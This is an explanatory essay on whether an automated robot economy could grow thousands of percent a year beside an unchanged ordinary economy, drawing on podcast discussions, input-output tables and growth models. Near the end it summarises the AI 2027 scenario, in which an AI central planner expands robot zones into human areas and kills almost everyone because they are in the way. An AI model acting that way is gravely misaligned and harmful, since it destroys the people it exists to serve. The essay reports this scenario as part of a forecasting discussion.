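# Could a robot economy grow thousands of percent a year while the rest of the economy stays the same?

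## The picture of a robot economy beside an unchanged one

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence, a robot economy is a part of the economy in which machines do all the work, including building more machines. Economists and forecasters disagree about how fast it could grow and how its growth would affect the rest of the economy, such as shops, restaurants, schools and hospitals. In April 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked two guests about a version of the idea in which the robot economy grows extremely fast while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

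The guests were Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. Both expect AI eventually to push economic growth above 30% a year. Patel found it odd to think of McDonald's or Home Depot, a chain of hardware stores, growing that fast. He instead imagined someone building a second Shenzhen, the Chinese manufacturing city, in a desert and filling it with robot factories that build more robot factories, plus laboratories for any work that needs experiments. An alien looking down might then see "a robot economy in the desert" growing 10,000% a year while the rest of the world stayed much the same. Erdil disagreed, mainly because he thinks AI would do better inside the existing economy.

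The desert picture combines four claims, any of which could fail while the others hold.

1. The robot sector can grow that fast. This depends on engineering: how long a set of mines, power plants, chip plants and robot factories needs to produce another such set.
2. It can do so without the rest of the economy. If it needs chips or engineers from outside, it can grow only as fast as outsiders supply them.
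3. Ordinary industries (everything outside the robot sector) stay as they are. But a huge neighbour might flood them with cheap equipment, or outbid them for steel and land, and either would change them.
4. The economy's totals behave in some particular way. The alien, who counts physical stuff, sees the desert and little else. A statistician who adds things up at market prices might see something quite different.

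Suppose the robot economy in the desert doubled its output every two months but bought a fixed share of its parts from firms with human staff. Those suppliers would have to double their output every two months too.

### Growth rates as doubling times

Growth rates in the thousands of percent are easier to understand as doubling times. If something grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 10,000% in a year multiplies the starting amount by 101, because it adds 100 times the original to the original.

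For comparison, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, adjusted for inflation, in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This figure is listed first in the table below.

| Growth per year | Size after one year (start = 1) | Doubling time | Size after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1.043 | 16.5 years | 1.13 |
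| 30% | 1.3 | 2.6 years | 2.2 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 year | 8 |
| 10,000% | 101 | 55 days | about 1 million |
| 50,000% | 501 | 41 days | about 126 million |

Moving from 10,000% to 50,000% annual growth shortens the doubling time by only two weeks, so the exact number of thousands matters much less than the gap between doubling in 55 days and doubling in a year. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using present-day American production methods would double roughly every year. That would be extremely fast by historical standards, but it is about a hundredth of the percentage growth in the desert picture. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* projects that physical labour would ultimately double in days or weeks. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that robot production currently doubles about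 every three years on average, or grows 26% a year.

The last column of the table also suggests that growth of 10,000% a year could only be brief. Philip Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that sunlight brings energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as humanity uses it. If a robot sector started with a thousandth of humanity's present energy use and always needed the same energy for each unit of output, growing 10,000% a year would raise its energy use to the equivalent of all that sunlight in a little over three years.

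### What GDP counts

Whether the desert would dominate the totals depends on what the totals include. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, flour that a bakery turns into bread isn't counted separately, because the value of the bread already includes it. GDP also equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, as BEA's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* explains.

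Consumption is what households buy for their own use, such as meals, haircuts and rent. Investment is what firms buy to produce things later, mostly buildings, machines and software, plus changes in their inventories. BEA does not deduct wear, so a machine that replaces a broken one counts as much as an additional one. A robot that builds other robots is investment, so it counts in GDP even though no household buys it.

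Nominal GDP values output at current prices, while real GDP removes the effect of price changes. According to BEA, US nominal GDP rose at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026 and real GDP at 4.3%; the difference is mostly inflation. In a sector whose products keep getting cheaper, real growth exceeds nominal growth, sometimes by a very large margin.

AI is already an example. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats America's AI data centres and laboratories as an island that imports electricity, chips and human labour and exports AI services. At current prices, the island's GDP grew about 145% a year in 2024 and 2025, reaching $250 billion, close to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, it grew about 2,600% a year, doubling every 77 days. At 2023 prices, its 2025 output was $31 trillion, roughly as much as the United States produces.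 Headline GDP growth stayed moderate over the same period.

The 2,600% figure calls for some caution because it depends on a price index for AI output at a fixed level of benchmark performance. That index falls 94% a year, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. They estimate, as an upper bound, that the quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to US real growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if they had passed fully into final output. The island is also not a robot sector, because it buys its chips and buildings from firms that employ many people. Still, a sector growing by thousands of percent a year beside a slow economy is not purely hypothetical, although this one's measured size is comparable to either the airline industry or the whole US economy, depending on the prices used.

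Sectors can grow at very different speeds, and real GDP growth is the average of every good's growth, weighted by its share of total spending. Statisticians keep updating these shares, a procedure known as chain-weighting. For example, if a good takes 20% of consumer spending, a 1% increase in its quantity adds 0.2% to real consumption (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*).

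The desert's effect on that average depends on its share of spending. If its products made up a hundredth of one percent of spending, growth of 10,000% would add at most one percentage point to total growth. If they made up a fifth of spending throughout the year, total output would more than double. That share can shift as prices change. If the quantity of a good rises 101-fold while its price falls to a 101st of what it was, people spend exactly as much on it as before. GDP growth therefore depends on what happens to the robot sector's prices as well as on how fast the sector grows.

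### Why workers limit growth today

According to Binder, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. They could in principle save far more and build far more factories, but this would not help much because nobody would be free to staff them. The author's comment under *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, gives the example of waking up to find twice as many factories, trains and mines, but no workers to run the extra ones.

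Growth theory contains a more general version of this idea. Capital, meaning machines and buildings, accumulates as output grows, but labour does not. The two work together and neither easily replaces the other, so the scarcer one limits output. Lasting growth has therefore required technology that lets each worker do more. Trammell and Korinek estimate that such technology has improved by about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution.

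China's boom shows how much growth investment can produce when labour is plentiful. Its economy grew by 10% or more a year in its fastest years, a rate that doubles output in about seven years. Erdil thinks the China of the late 1990s and 2000s is a fair guide to what 30% growth would feel like, although China grew more slowly. He told Patel that China accumulated an enormous amount of capital, but its workforce did not grow comparably. With AI, he expects both to grow together.

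Machines that can do every job, including the job of making more such machines, would remove the limit. The extreme case in Trammell and Korinek has machines substituting perfectly for people:

Y = AK + BL

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of human workers, and B is how productive those workers are. A is "how many machines a machine can build per year". If the economy reinvests a fraction s of what the machines make, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate sA − d, which doesn't depend on the number of workers.

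Suppose each machine builds one machine a year and 5% of machines wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, the stock of machines grows 15% in a year, and if they consume nothing, it grows 95%. For the stock to grow 10,000% in a year, every machine would have to produce a copy of itself every 55 days, with each copy starting work at once and none going to any other use. Because robots need materials and power to build more robots, the whole supply chain, including smelters and power stations, would also have to copy itself every 55 days.

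Trammell and Korinek also write down an economy that looks a good deal like the desert and its surroundings, with a robot-only sector beside an ordinary one:

Y = A(1 − z)K + (zK)^α (BL)^(1 − α)

A fraction z of the machines serves as equipment for human workers, and the rest work in the robot sector. The number α, between 0 and 1, says how much equipment matters to ordinary production. Owners put machines wherever they earn more, so equipment in the ordinary sector ends up earning the same return as robots, which is A. Solving for the amount of that equipment gives

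zK = BL (α/A)^(1/(1 − α))

and K has dropped out of the right-hand side. Once the robot sector is under way it can multiply many times over, while ordinary industries keep the same equipment and the same output. In this model, at least, everything else really can stay as it was.

The rest of the economy stays the same only while robots get no better at building robots. If α is one third and A doubles, ordinary industries keep about 35% of their equipment and 71% of their output, because the machines earn more elsewhere. If human workers become more productive at the same time, that offsets some or all of the loss. The model also assumes that both sectors make the same product, so it has no relative prices and no customers who want a restaurant meal rather than another robot. It therefore can't be used to predict spending shares.

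### Four positions

There are four main views of the desert picture. Binder and *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* argue that a robot sector could grow on its own if it made nearly everything it needed, because it would never have to wait for industries that weren't growing. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth would spread through the whole economy, because AI gains more from using existing markets and supply chains than from operating separately. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that slow parts of the economy limit total output, and that growth speeds up only once automation has removed the vast majority of these "weak links". Trammell argues that real GDP cannot settle the question, because self-replicating robots could cause an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

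These positions conflict less than they seem to. Binder forecasts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, whereas Jones writes about economic growth as a whole. A desert full of factories could double its output every year, as Binder expects, while the country's measured growth stayed as modest as Jones's weak links imply.

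## The case for a robot sector that grows on its own

Estimates of what AI could add to an economy often use a simple ceiling. If AI completely automates a fraction X of the economy and leaves the rest unchanged, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − X) times its starting level, because every unit of output still needs its share of the unautomated work. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, uses this formula to estimate that automating all software, about 2% of the economy, would raise GDP by about 2%, and that automating all cognitive work, perhaps 30% of the economy, would raise it by a little over 40%. The post adds that the gains could be larger if AI also made other industries more productive, for instance through new inventions.

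The January 2026 LessWrong essay, by someone who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, responds to this kind of estimate. It objects that the ceiling treats the whole economy as one production process in which every part must grow in step. The essay instead describes the economy as a graph, or network, of industries linked by what they buy from one another. A cluster of industries can then grow by itself, provided it buys nothing essential from industries that aren't growing. For example, mines and machine builders could produce ten times as much without lawyers having to file ten times as many lawsuits.

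The author concedes that the ceiling is a good approximation for small changes, but argues that with larger ones, people find ways around whatever isn't growing. The essay's example is the industrial revolution, when factories needed workers who were busy growing food, and farm machinery freed them. This only partly supports the author, because although the mix of goods changed enormously, the farms that gave up workers had to change too.

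A robot cluster would differ from today's industries because it would have no workers. Almost every industry now depends on human labour, and workers eat, see doctors and send their children to school, so even a steel mill depends indirectly on farms, hospitals and teachers. Robots need power, chips and materials instead, so an automated core of mines and factories would lose most of its links to the consumer economy. The author thinks it could then keep growing even if AI never replaced hospital doctors or led to more housing in San Francisco.

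Such a core might still have to buy a few things, such as semiconductors or rare earths, which the author calls "vitamins". How much they matter depends on how much the core buys at first. Suppose it needs one kind of chip from outside and starts by buying a thousandth of the world's supply. Even if the chip makers never expand, the core can grow a thousandfold, or ten doublings, before it needs the entire supply. After that it can grow only as fast as they do, unless it learns to make the chips or do without them. Ten doublings would take ten years at one doubling a year, but only a year and a half in Patel's desert. The author accepts a version of this, writing in reply to a commenter that the limit will apply at first, but not once the core makes enough of its own inputs.

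### The industries in a machine economy

Binder reaches a similar conclusion from government statistics. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses input-output tables, the official record of what each industry buys from every other, for 398 American industries. He looks for a mix of industries that could keep expanding together with no outside help. If x is the list of what each industry produces in a year, the mix has to satisfy

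x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what the industries use up in production, such as the steel that goes into trucks. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the additional equipment the industries need to grow at rate g. Household consumption and exports don't appear, because Binder sets both to zero when he calculates the fastest possible growth, which is roughly one doubling a year.

The equation gives self-sufficiency an exact meaning. Everything that any industry uses, wears out or installs has to come from an industry on the same list. The mix that grows fastest looks very different from the present American economy:

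| Industry | Share of US output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The six industries that already exist grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Robots themselves make up a surprisingly small share. Binder cautions against taking the shares too literally, because they are calculated at current prices, which would shift a great deal as the economy changed.

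This is why Binder claims that how fast a machine economy can grow doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. The argument is sound for doctors and babysitters, who serve households and wouldn't be needed at a steelworks without people. Lawyers are a weaker example, since companies buy a good deal of legal work. Binder's figures for running a data centre also include advertising, real estate and computer services, and he assumes that AI has automated those industries too. A machine economy would therefore need quite a lot of automated office work as well as automated factories, though office work may be easier for AI than factory work.

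The equation also doesn't show whether a machine economy will come about. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems a fair reading of the tables. Binder expects an explosion because of competition, since companies and countries that reinvest most of their output soon outproduce those that don't.

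### From a robot back to the copper mine

A robot's supply chain shows how much the cluster would have to contain. A robot needs roughly the same things as a car, namely metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. Binder approximates the inputs of a robot factory as 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment.

The coils in a robot's motors are usually copper wire. Copper mines now dig ore that is only about 0.5% copper, so a tonne of metal requires at least 200 tonnes of ore. Digging, hauling and crushing that ore takes excavators, trucks and mills, all made largely of steel. Steel requires iron ore, coal, electricity and a steelworks. The electricity requires a power station and a grid, which require concrete, steel, machinery and a lot more copper. Each robot draws about a kilowatt while it works, and the data centre that runs its AI needs power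 as well. Many of the machines used in these steps contain electric motors, so they need copper too.

A self-sufficient sector has to close all of these loops. If it can make everything in a motor except the insulation on the wire, it still can't make a motor. But it has some freedom to change materials and designs. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same thickness, and motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger for the same power, which most factories could tolerate. The graph essay likewise predicts that a core blocked by a patent could usually fall back on older technology, with some loss of efficiency.

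Product design can remove some obstacles too. A commenter under the essay recalled that Tesla had great trouble getting robots to handle floppy materials such as cloth and insulation, and kept people on the assembly line for that work. The essay's author agreed that soft materials are a problem and that wiring harnesses still need people, but said engineers can often avoid them, for example by replacing flexible wires with rigid stamped metal. Refrigerator makers produce insulating foam inside the cavity, so nobody has to handle a sheet of it. A robot economy could make products chosen to suit robots, while today's manufacturers can do so only within the limits of what their customers want.

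Magnets are harder to supply. Many compact motors use powerful permanent magnets, and those that have to work at high temperatures contain 2% to 4% dysprosium, a rare earth that comes mainly from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Motors without rare earths also exist, but they have their own drawbacks. No single desert is likely to contain good deposits of everything on the list, so a robot sector would need mines in many places or would have to trade for minerals. It would look more like a network of mines, ports and factories without human workers than a single city in the desert.

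### How hard the cluster is to cut out

One commenter thinks the essay greatly underestimates how much industries depend on each other. Nearly everything requires concrete, steel, copper wire and many other staples, directly or through its inputs, and the commenter estimates that almost every product is within three steps of them in the supply chain. A self-contained settlement in the Australian outback would have to make nearly all of these staples about as cheaply as the rest of the world does. That would require an economy as big as a large country's, containing most industries, so the 1/(1 − X) ceiling would still apply inside the settlement.

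Part of this objection supports the essay's argument. The links in the network have a direction. Hospitals need steel, for example, but a steelworks with no human staff doesn't need hospitals. If everything draws on the same list of staples, a cluster that makes those staples already has most of what it needs, and it can leave out the many industries that use steel and copper but supply nothing to their producers. The ceiling would still apply to any essential input that the settlement failed to automate, but not to restaurants, however many steps away they were.

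The point about size is harder to answer. Binder's equation can't settle it because it applies equally at any scale. If a certain mix of industries can sustain itself, the equation implies that a mix a million times smaller can too. But a millionth of a steelworks is useless, and making things in tiny quantities tends to be very expensive. The tables therefore give the proportions of a self-sufficient economy but no minimum size. The essay concedes that the core would be very big, but expects it to be far smaller than all of present-day manufacturing, most of which makes consumer goods. A broadly sympathetic commenter listed the size of the smallest closed loop that could be built from today's starting point as one of the main unknowns.

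Computer chips are probably the most difficult case, because anyone building a second supply chain in a desert would have to copy some of the most specialised factories in the world. Very few companies can design AI chips, and very few factories can make them. *Introducing Plan A*, a post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China on AI, relies on this concentration, which makes the supply easier to control. It names Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China among the manufacturers.

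Binder's tables don't capture this difficulty well. His model has no foreign trade, so it treats a chip from Taiwan as something American industry could make with its usual mix of inputs, at the usual cost. Readers discussed the problem in the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One suspected that chips could become the main bottleneck, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first, since nobody knows whether a huge increase in spending can quickly expand such a complex industry with such long lead times. Another suggested that only the most advanced chips might be a problem, which depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with light.

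Binder replied that chips make up too little of a machine economy's equipment to hold back its growth, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that builders can make up for long lead times by adding more capacity. His figures put the cost of chips at only about $1,600 for each worker replaced. An eight-processor server, including its share of the data centre, costs about $425,000 and replaces around 130 workers, and about half of that money goes on semiconductors. But the calculation depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain, and plausible estimates of that vary by a factor of 10,000. Binder grants that if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing, chips could slow growth considerably, although he expects that problem to fade as AI gets cheaper to run.

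The two sides are partly answering different questions. Binder's first calculation describes an economy that is already set up for fast growth and has all the chip plants it needs, in the right proportion. The sceptical reader is asking how to get there from a world with only a handful of such plants. Chips are also essential despite their low price, since a robot without its $1,600 worth of them would do no work. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that one of the broader industries in his tables might hide a bottleneck. For now, chips are the best reason to doubt that a new robot sector could stop depending on the rest of the economy early on.

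### The tasks left over for people

Some jobs might stay hard to automate for years, but Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects that by then somebody would have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks.

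The graph essay argues against this same ceiling of 20, which is the value of 1/(1 − X) when X is 95%. Binder accepts the arithmetic but points out that it leaves a lot of room for growth. How long growth takes to reach the ceiling depends on its speed.

| Tasks that still need people | Possible growth with the same workforce | Time at one doubling a year | Time at 10,000% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
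| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 years | 8 months |
| 1 in 100 | 100-fold | 6.6 years | 12 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000-fold | 10 years | 18 months |

Engineers would have more than four years to automate the last 5% of the work at Binder's pace, but only eight months in Patel's desert. To get through even its first year without recruiting more people, an economy growing 10,000% a year could leave only about 1% of tasks to humans.

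The argument also assumes that the released workers can do whatever is left. One reader of the graph essay doubted this, because a steelworker can't become a translator overnight and switching careers gets harder with age. If the remaining work were repairing lithography machines, 95% of the old workforce might be of little use for a long time. AI could help by giving them step-by-step instructions, but Binder's twentyfold figure is still best read as an upper limit.

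Another difficulty is that a robot sector that needs even a little human labour could leave the rest of the economy unchanged only while it was small. Binder has in mind an economy that is automating its existing factories and offices, which frees workers. If shops and schools carry on exactly as before, they free nobody, and a new robot sector would have to hire its workers. This would hardly matter at first. If a sector with 16,000 human employees grew a hundredfold and still needed the same number of employees for each unit of output, it would need 1.6 million people, or about 1% of the American labour force of 160 million. Growing another hundredfold would take every worker in the country, and well before that the sector would be taking workers from restaurants and other businesses.

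A robot sector would need a good deal from the rest of the economy at the beginning. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an autonomous sector that the existing economy has to supply with goods until the sector can sustain itself. His claim that such a sector needs nothing from the non-automated economy applies only after that point.

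### Hanson's em cities

The economist Robin Hanson described a separate machine economy a decade before Patel's desert example. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software. He calls the resulting minds "ems", short for emulations. Once running an em costs less than feeding and housing a person, ems take over most work.

Hanson's explanation for their rapid growth is close to Binder's. In the article *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he argues that farming societies ran short of good land, while industrial societies run short of skilled workers. An em is a computer file that runs on hardware, and factories can make that hardware as fast as they make the machines that ems operate, so the shortage of workers disappears. He thinks such an economy might double in a month, a week or even less. In the book, he gives a doubling time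 of a few weeks.

He bases the book's estimate partly on how long present-day factories would take to produce their own mass in new equipment, and partly on past jumps in growth. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in recent industrial times, and he supposes that another jump of similar size may follow. Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from. The factory estimate is better evidence, but a factory can't copy itself without the mines and power stations that supply it, so Binder counts those too.

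Hanson expects most ems to live in a handful of enormous, dense cities, or perhaps just one. Doubling a city's population today tends to raise output per person by about 10%, but the added traffic limits how large cities get. Ems could meet in virtual offices without traveling, so traffic would limit their cities less. Humans would live far away, "mostly enjoying a comfortable retirement on their em-economy investments", Hanson writes in a passage quoted in a critical review of the book (Econlib, 2016).

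Geographically, Hanson's scenario looks a lot like Patel's. But in Hanson's version, ordinary industries do not carry on as before, because ems do human jobs for less and the fast economy takes over most of the world's production. Humans retire and live on income from the em cities, much as shareholders would.

### The zones in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, comes even closer to the robot factories in the desert. In one of its two endings, the United States and China both set up networks of special economic zones in 2028 to speed up a military build-up. The governments waive most regulations there, and an AI acts as central planner. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of their capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month.

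Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains the choice of location in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. AIs don't care where they live, so a government can give them any random desert to cover with factories. He thinks the zones can't come first, though, and that the AIs might have to start with existing car factories, probably somewhere like Detroit, with human workers living in a normal city. His historical model is Willow Run, the factory Ford built for the US government in the Second World War. Three years after the government's request, it was finishing a bomber every hour. Ford had almost unlimited money and drew on its existing plants and staff. Alexander remains sceptical that superintelligent AI could make a comparable conversion in one year, as the scenario supposes.

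The zones in the scenario depend heavily on people at the start. Displaced workers move in for very high pay, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses on how to build each factory. According to the scenario, a fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, but the zones grow faster than that because they trade with the human economy. According to a footnote, this trade matters most early on, when the robots need shipments from outside and there is plenty of old equipment to strip for parts. Later the robots make more for themselves, and their needs outgrow what the human economy can supply.

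So the forecasters picture a robot sector separating after a period of heavy trade, and they expect that trade to speed up the separation. Their scenario is a story, so it can't show that the final step to self-sufficiency would work, but it deals with the starting problem more concretely than the graph essay does.

Ordinary industries don't stay the same in this story either. People lose their jobs in 2028, before the zones have grown much. By 2029, most live on a generous basic income or pretend to work, while a few niche businesses still sell things to the robots, such as scrap from disused machinery. In early 2030, the robot economy runs out of room in its zones and expands into the areas where people live. Within months, the AI kills almost everyone because they are in the way.

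## The case for growth across the whole economy

*AI 2027* argues that trade with people would help robot zones grow until they no longer needed to trade. Erdil and Besiroglu also think such trade would be valuable, but conclude that AI would have little reason to leave the ordinary economy.

In the conversation with Patel, Erdil separated what is physically possible from what would be efficient. AI can help make chips and robots, which then run more AI, and that loop needs a minimum amount of industry. He thinks the minimum could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably larger than one Shenzhen in a desert. But he doubts that anyone would build only the minimum when expanding more broadly would work better. He could therefore accept much of the argument that a closed group of industries can grow alone, without expecting growth to be confined to a desert.

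Even the minimum is disputed. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI systems could run their own mines, factories and chip plants without any human input. Cotra thinks they could do so soon, while Lee thinks they might never be able to.

### What a separate economy would give up

Chip makers buy materials and equipment from all over the world. Erdil thinks doubling or tripling that supply chain would be very hard, and doing it from a desert would be even more expensive.

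Existing suppliers would remain useful for longer if the robot sector grew more slowly. If the sector started at a thousandth of the size of an unchanging outside economy, it would catch up in 18 months at 10,000% a year and in 26 years at 30%. Integration therefore makes much more sense at the growth rates Erdil and Besiroglu usually discuss than at Patel's.

A robot economy in a desert would also be short of data. Language models learn from text that people have put on the internet over about 30 years, and the largest training sets contain tens of trillions of tokens, or pieces of words. Erdil told Patel that training a leading model on only 100 billion tokens would be very difficult. He expects AI to need similarly broad data to learn new skills, and thinks companies will get it most cheaply by putting AI to work in many places. OpenAI already collects some data this way when it shows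 ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better.

Patel objected that a robot economy could learn from its own factories without doing business with a podcast company. That seems right for making robots, because a thousand robot factories would produce plenty of data about that work. They would produce very little data about nursing or cooking, but a closed robot economy wouldn't need either. The data argument is more convincing for the early years, when engineers still have to teach robots general dexterity and a warehouse or kitchen offers more variety than an assembly line.

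Erdil and Besiroglu also think that much of technology comes from producing things at scale. Besiroglu said that nobody had a design for the 2025 solar panel 20 years earlier. Firms built panels, learned from building them and benefited from better materials that other industries had developed. Erdil's example is the light bulb. Edison tried many filaments before finding one that worked well in a product. Hardly any American homes had electricity then, so he also had to build power stations and lines.

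A large market helps to pay for this kind of work. If an invention costs $10 billion to develop, a million buyers have to contribute $10,000 each, while a billion buyers contribute only $10 each. Besiroglu argues that nobody can specialise in something like semiconductors if the economy is too small, because too few customers would share the fixed costs. This would be a real handicap for a new robot sector, but the handicap would shrink as the sector grew. A sector that reinvests nearly everything buys most of its own machines, so each doubling of the sector would double the market for them.

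Their last reason is that inventions depend on one another. Erdil suggests that better smelting in the late nineteenth century may have been crucial to aircraft. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) describe technology as a tree in which each invention needs earlier ones. They note that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, which suggests that an invention comes quickly once its prerequisites exist.

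The tree doesn't show that every industry matters to every other. Aircraft needed metallurgy but not restaurants, and a robot sector could use the Hall–Héroult process without reinventing it. A better argument for breadth is that nobody knows in advance where new discoveries will come from. Patel himself gave the example of wartime work on radio, which led to radio telescopes that picked up the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. A robot sector that copied only the industries known to be necessary might miss such connections, although its robots could still read about discoveries made elsewhere.

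Broad growth in this sense can come from new products, without McDonald's selling 30% more burgers every year. Besiroglu pointed out that the Industrial Revolution brought new products in nearly every major sector, including transport, food and medicine, as well as more crops and houses of the old kind. He expects most of the growth from AI to come from new products too.

### Where AI would earn its money

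In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett argue that AI will benefit the economy mainly by automating work of many kinds, whereas many leaders of AI companies expect the main benefit to come from faster science. They calculate that private and public research and development together added about 0.4 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year, so research explains roughly a fifth of that growth. More and better equipment for each worker explains about half, and much of the rest comes from things like better management and learning on the job.

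Erdil and Barnett estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company with an AI that could do any job would therefore find most of its market outside research.

They add that researchers are hard to replace. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could do most other jobs as well. They expect the effects of AI to be "diffuse and salient", with large and visible waves of job losses before growth becomes extremely fast.

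These figures are good evidence that AI won't transform the economy from inside a research lab. They are weaker evidence against a robot economy in the desert, because filling a desert with factories is an enormous investment in equipment, and such investment explains half of past productivity growth.

Wages also show where AI could earn money at first, but growth may be fastest elsewhere. A robot that builds robots, for example, could add more to growth than a robot cook because it increases the number of robots. A government that feared a rival might also care more about industrial and military strength than revenue, which is why the governments in *AI 2027* set up their zones.

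### AI agents since April 2025

Erdil and Besiroglu gave Patel their views on AI's abilities in April 2025, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Erdil said at the time that AI couldn't even book a flight properly, though he expected that to change by the end of the year. He estimated that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was a little earlier.

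By late 2026, AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled person days or weeks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimates that agents can already handle some software tasks that take people more than a hundred hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 to just under 30%, nearly double the earlier figure. Messier work is still difficult. A podcast episode from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes trials in which AI managers run a real café and a shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

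This progress weakens one part of the case for breadth and supports another. AI seems to be advancing faster in software and AI research than in ordinary jobs, whereas Erdil and Barnett expected it to automate much ordinary work first. Progress has been fastest on tasks that a computer can check easily, which an AI can practise without any customers. It is harder to check whether a café is well run, and for work like that, the argument that AI has to learn from wide deployment still looks sound.

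The founders still expect AI to affect the whole economy. In October 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that it could raise productivity in virtually every part of the economy and would eventually automate virtually all human jobs, although they gave no date.

### What 30% growth means

The 30% figure comes from the definition of explosive growth used by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*: a year in which the world's real output is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with the earlier peak excludes growth that is only recovery from a disaster. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even.

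Thirty percent is a threshold, so faster growth would count too. Besiroglu told Patel that the economy might double in about a year, based on how quickly an AI chip could pay for itself. In a simple model from 2023, output depends on workers and equipment, and the economy can buy more of both because AI systems do the work of people. Growth then passes 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here c is the cost of the computing needed to replace one worker, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000, so saving 20%, a normal rate for a Western country, would be enough. The estimate leaves out the cost of robots. It also depends on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If that amount were ten times their best guess, the economy would have to save everything it produced.

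Like Trammell and Korinek's model, this one contains only one product, so any growth in it is growth of the whole economy. It therefore can't settle whether growth would be broad. Patel was asking about an economy in which some industries grow much faster than others. Besiroglu accepts that slow industries can hold back total growth, but he wants critics to say by how much.

### Growth that stops at borders

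Patel asked whether extremely fast growth would be concentrated in one spot in the desert. Erdil thinks fast growth might well begin in a small part of the world, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, and eventually reach most of it. Until then, he expects growth rates to differ most sharply across legal borders, because he thinks regulation will be the main obstacle. Growth would be more even within a country that let companies use AI widely, and much slower in a neighbouring country that did not.

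He told Patel that Britain and the Netherlands led the Industrial Revolution in a similar way, and other countries had to catch up. Besiroglu said a place like the United Arab Emirates might welcome AI early and others might copy its rules, though Erdil stressed that this was an illustration and not a prediction.

The differences could become very large. If two countries started at the same size and one grew 30% a year while the other grew 3%, the faster one would be about ten times as large after a decade. From space, this would look a little like Patel's desert, but the fast-growing region would include shops, hospitals and restaurants as well as factories.

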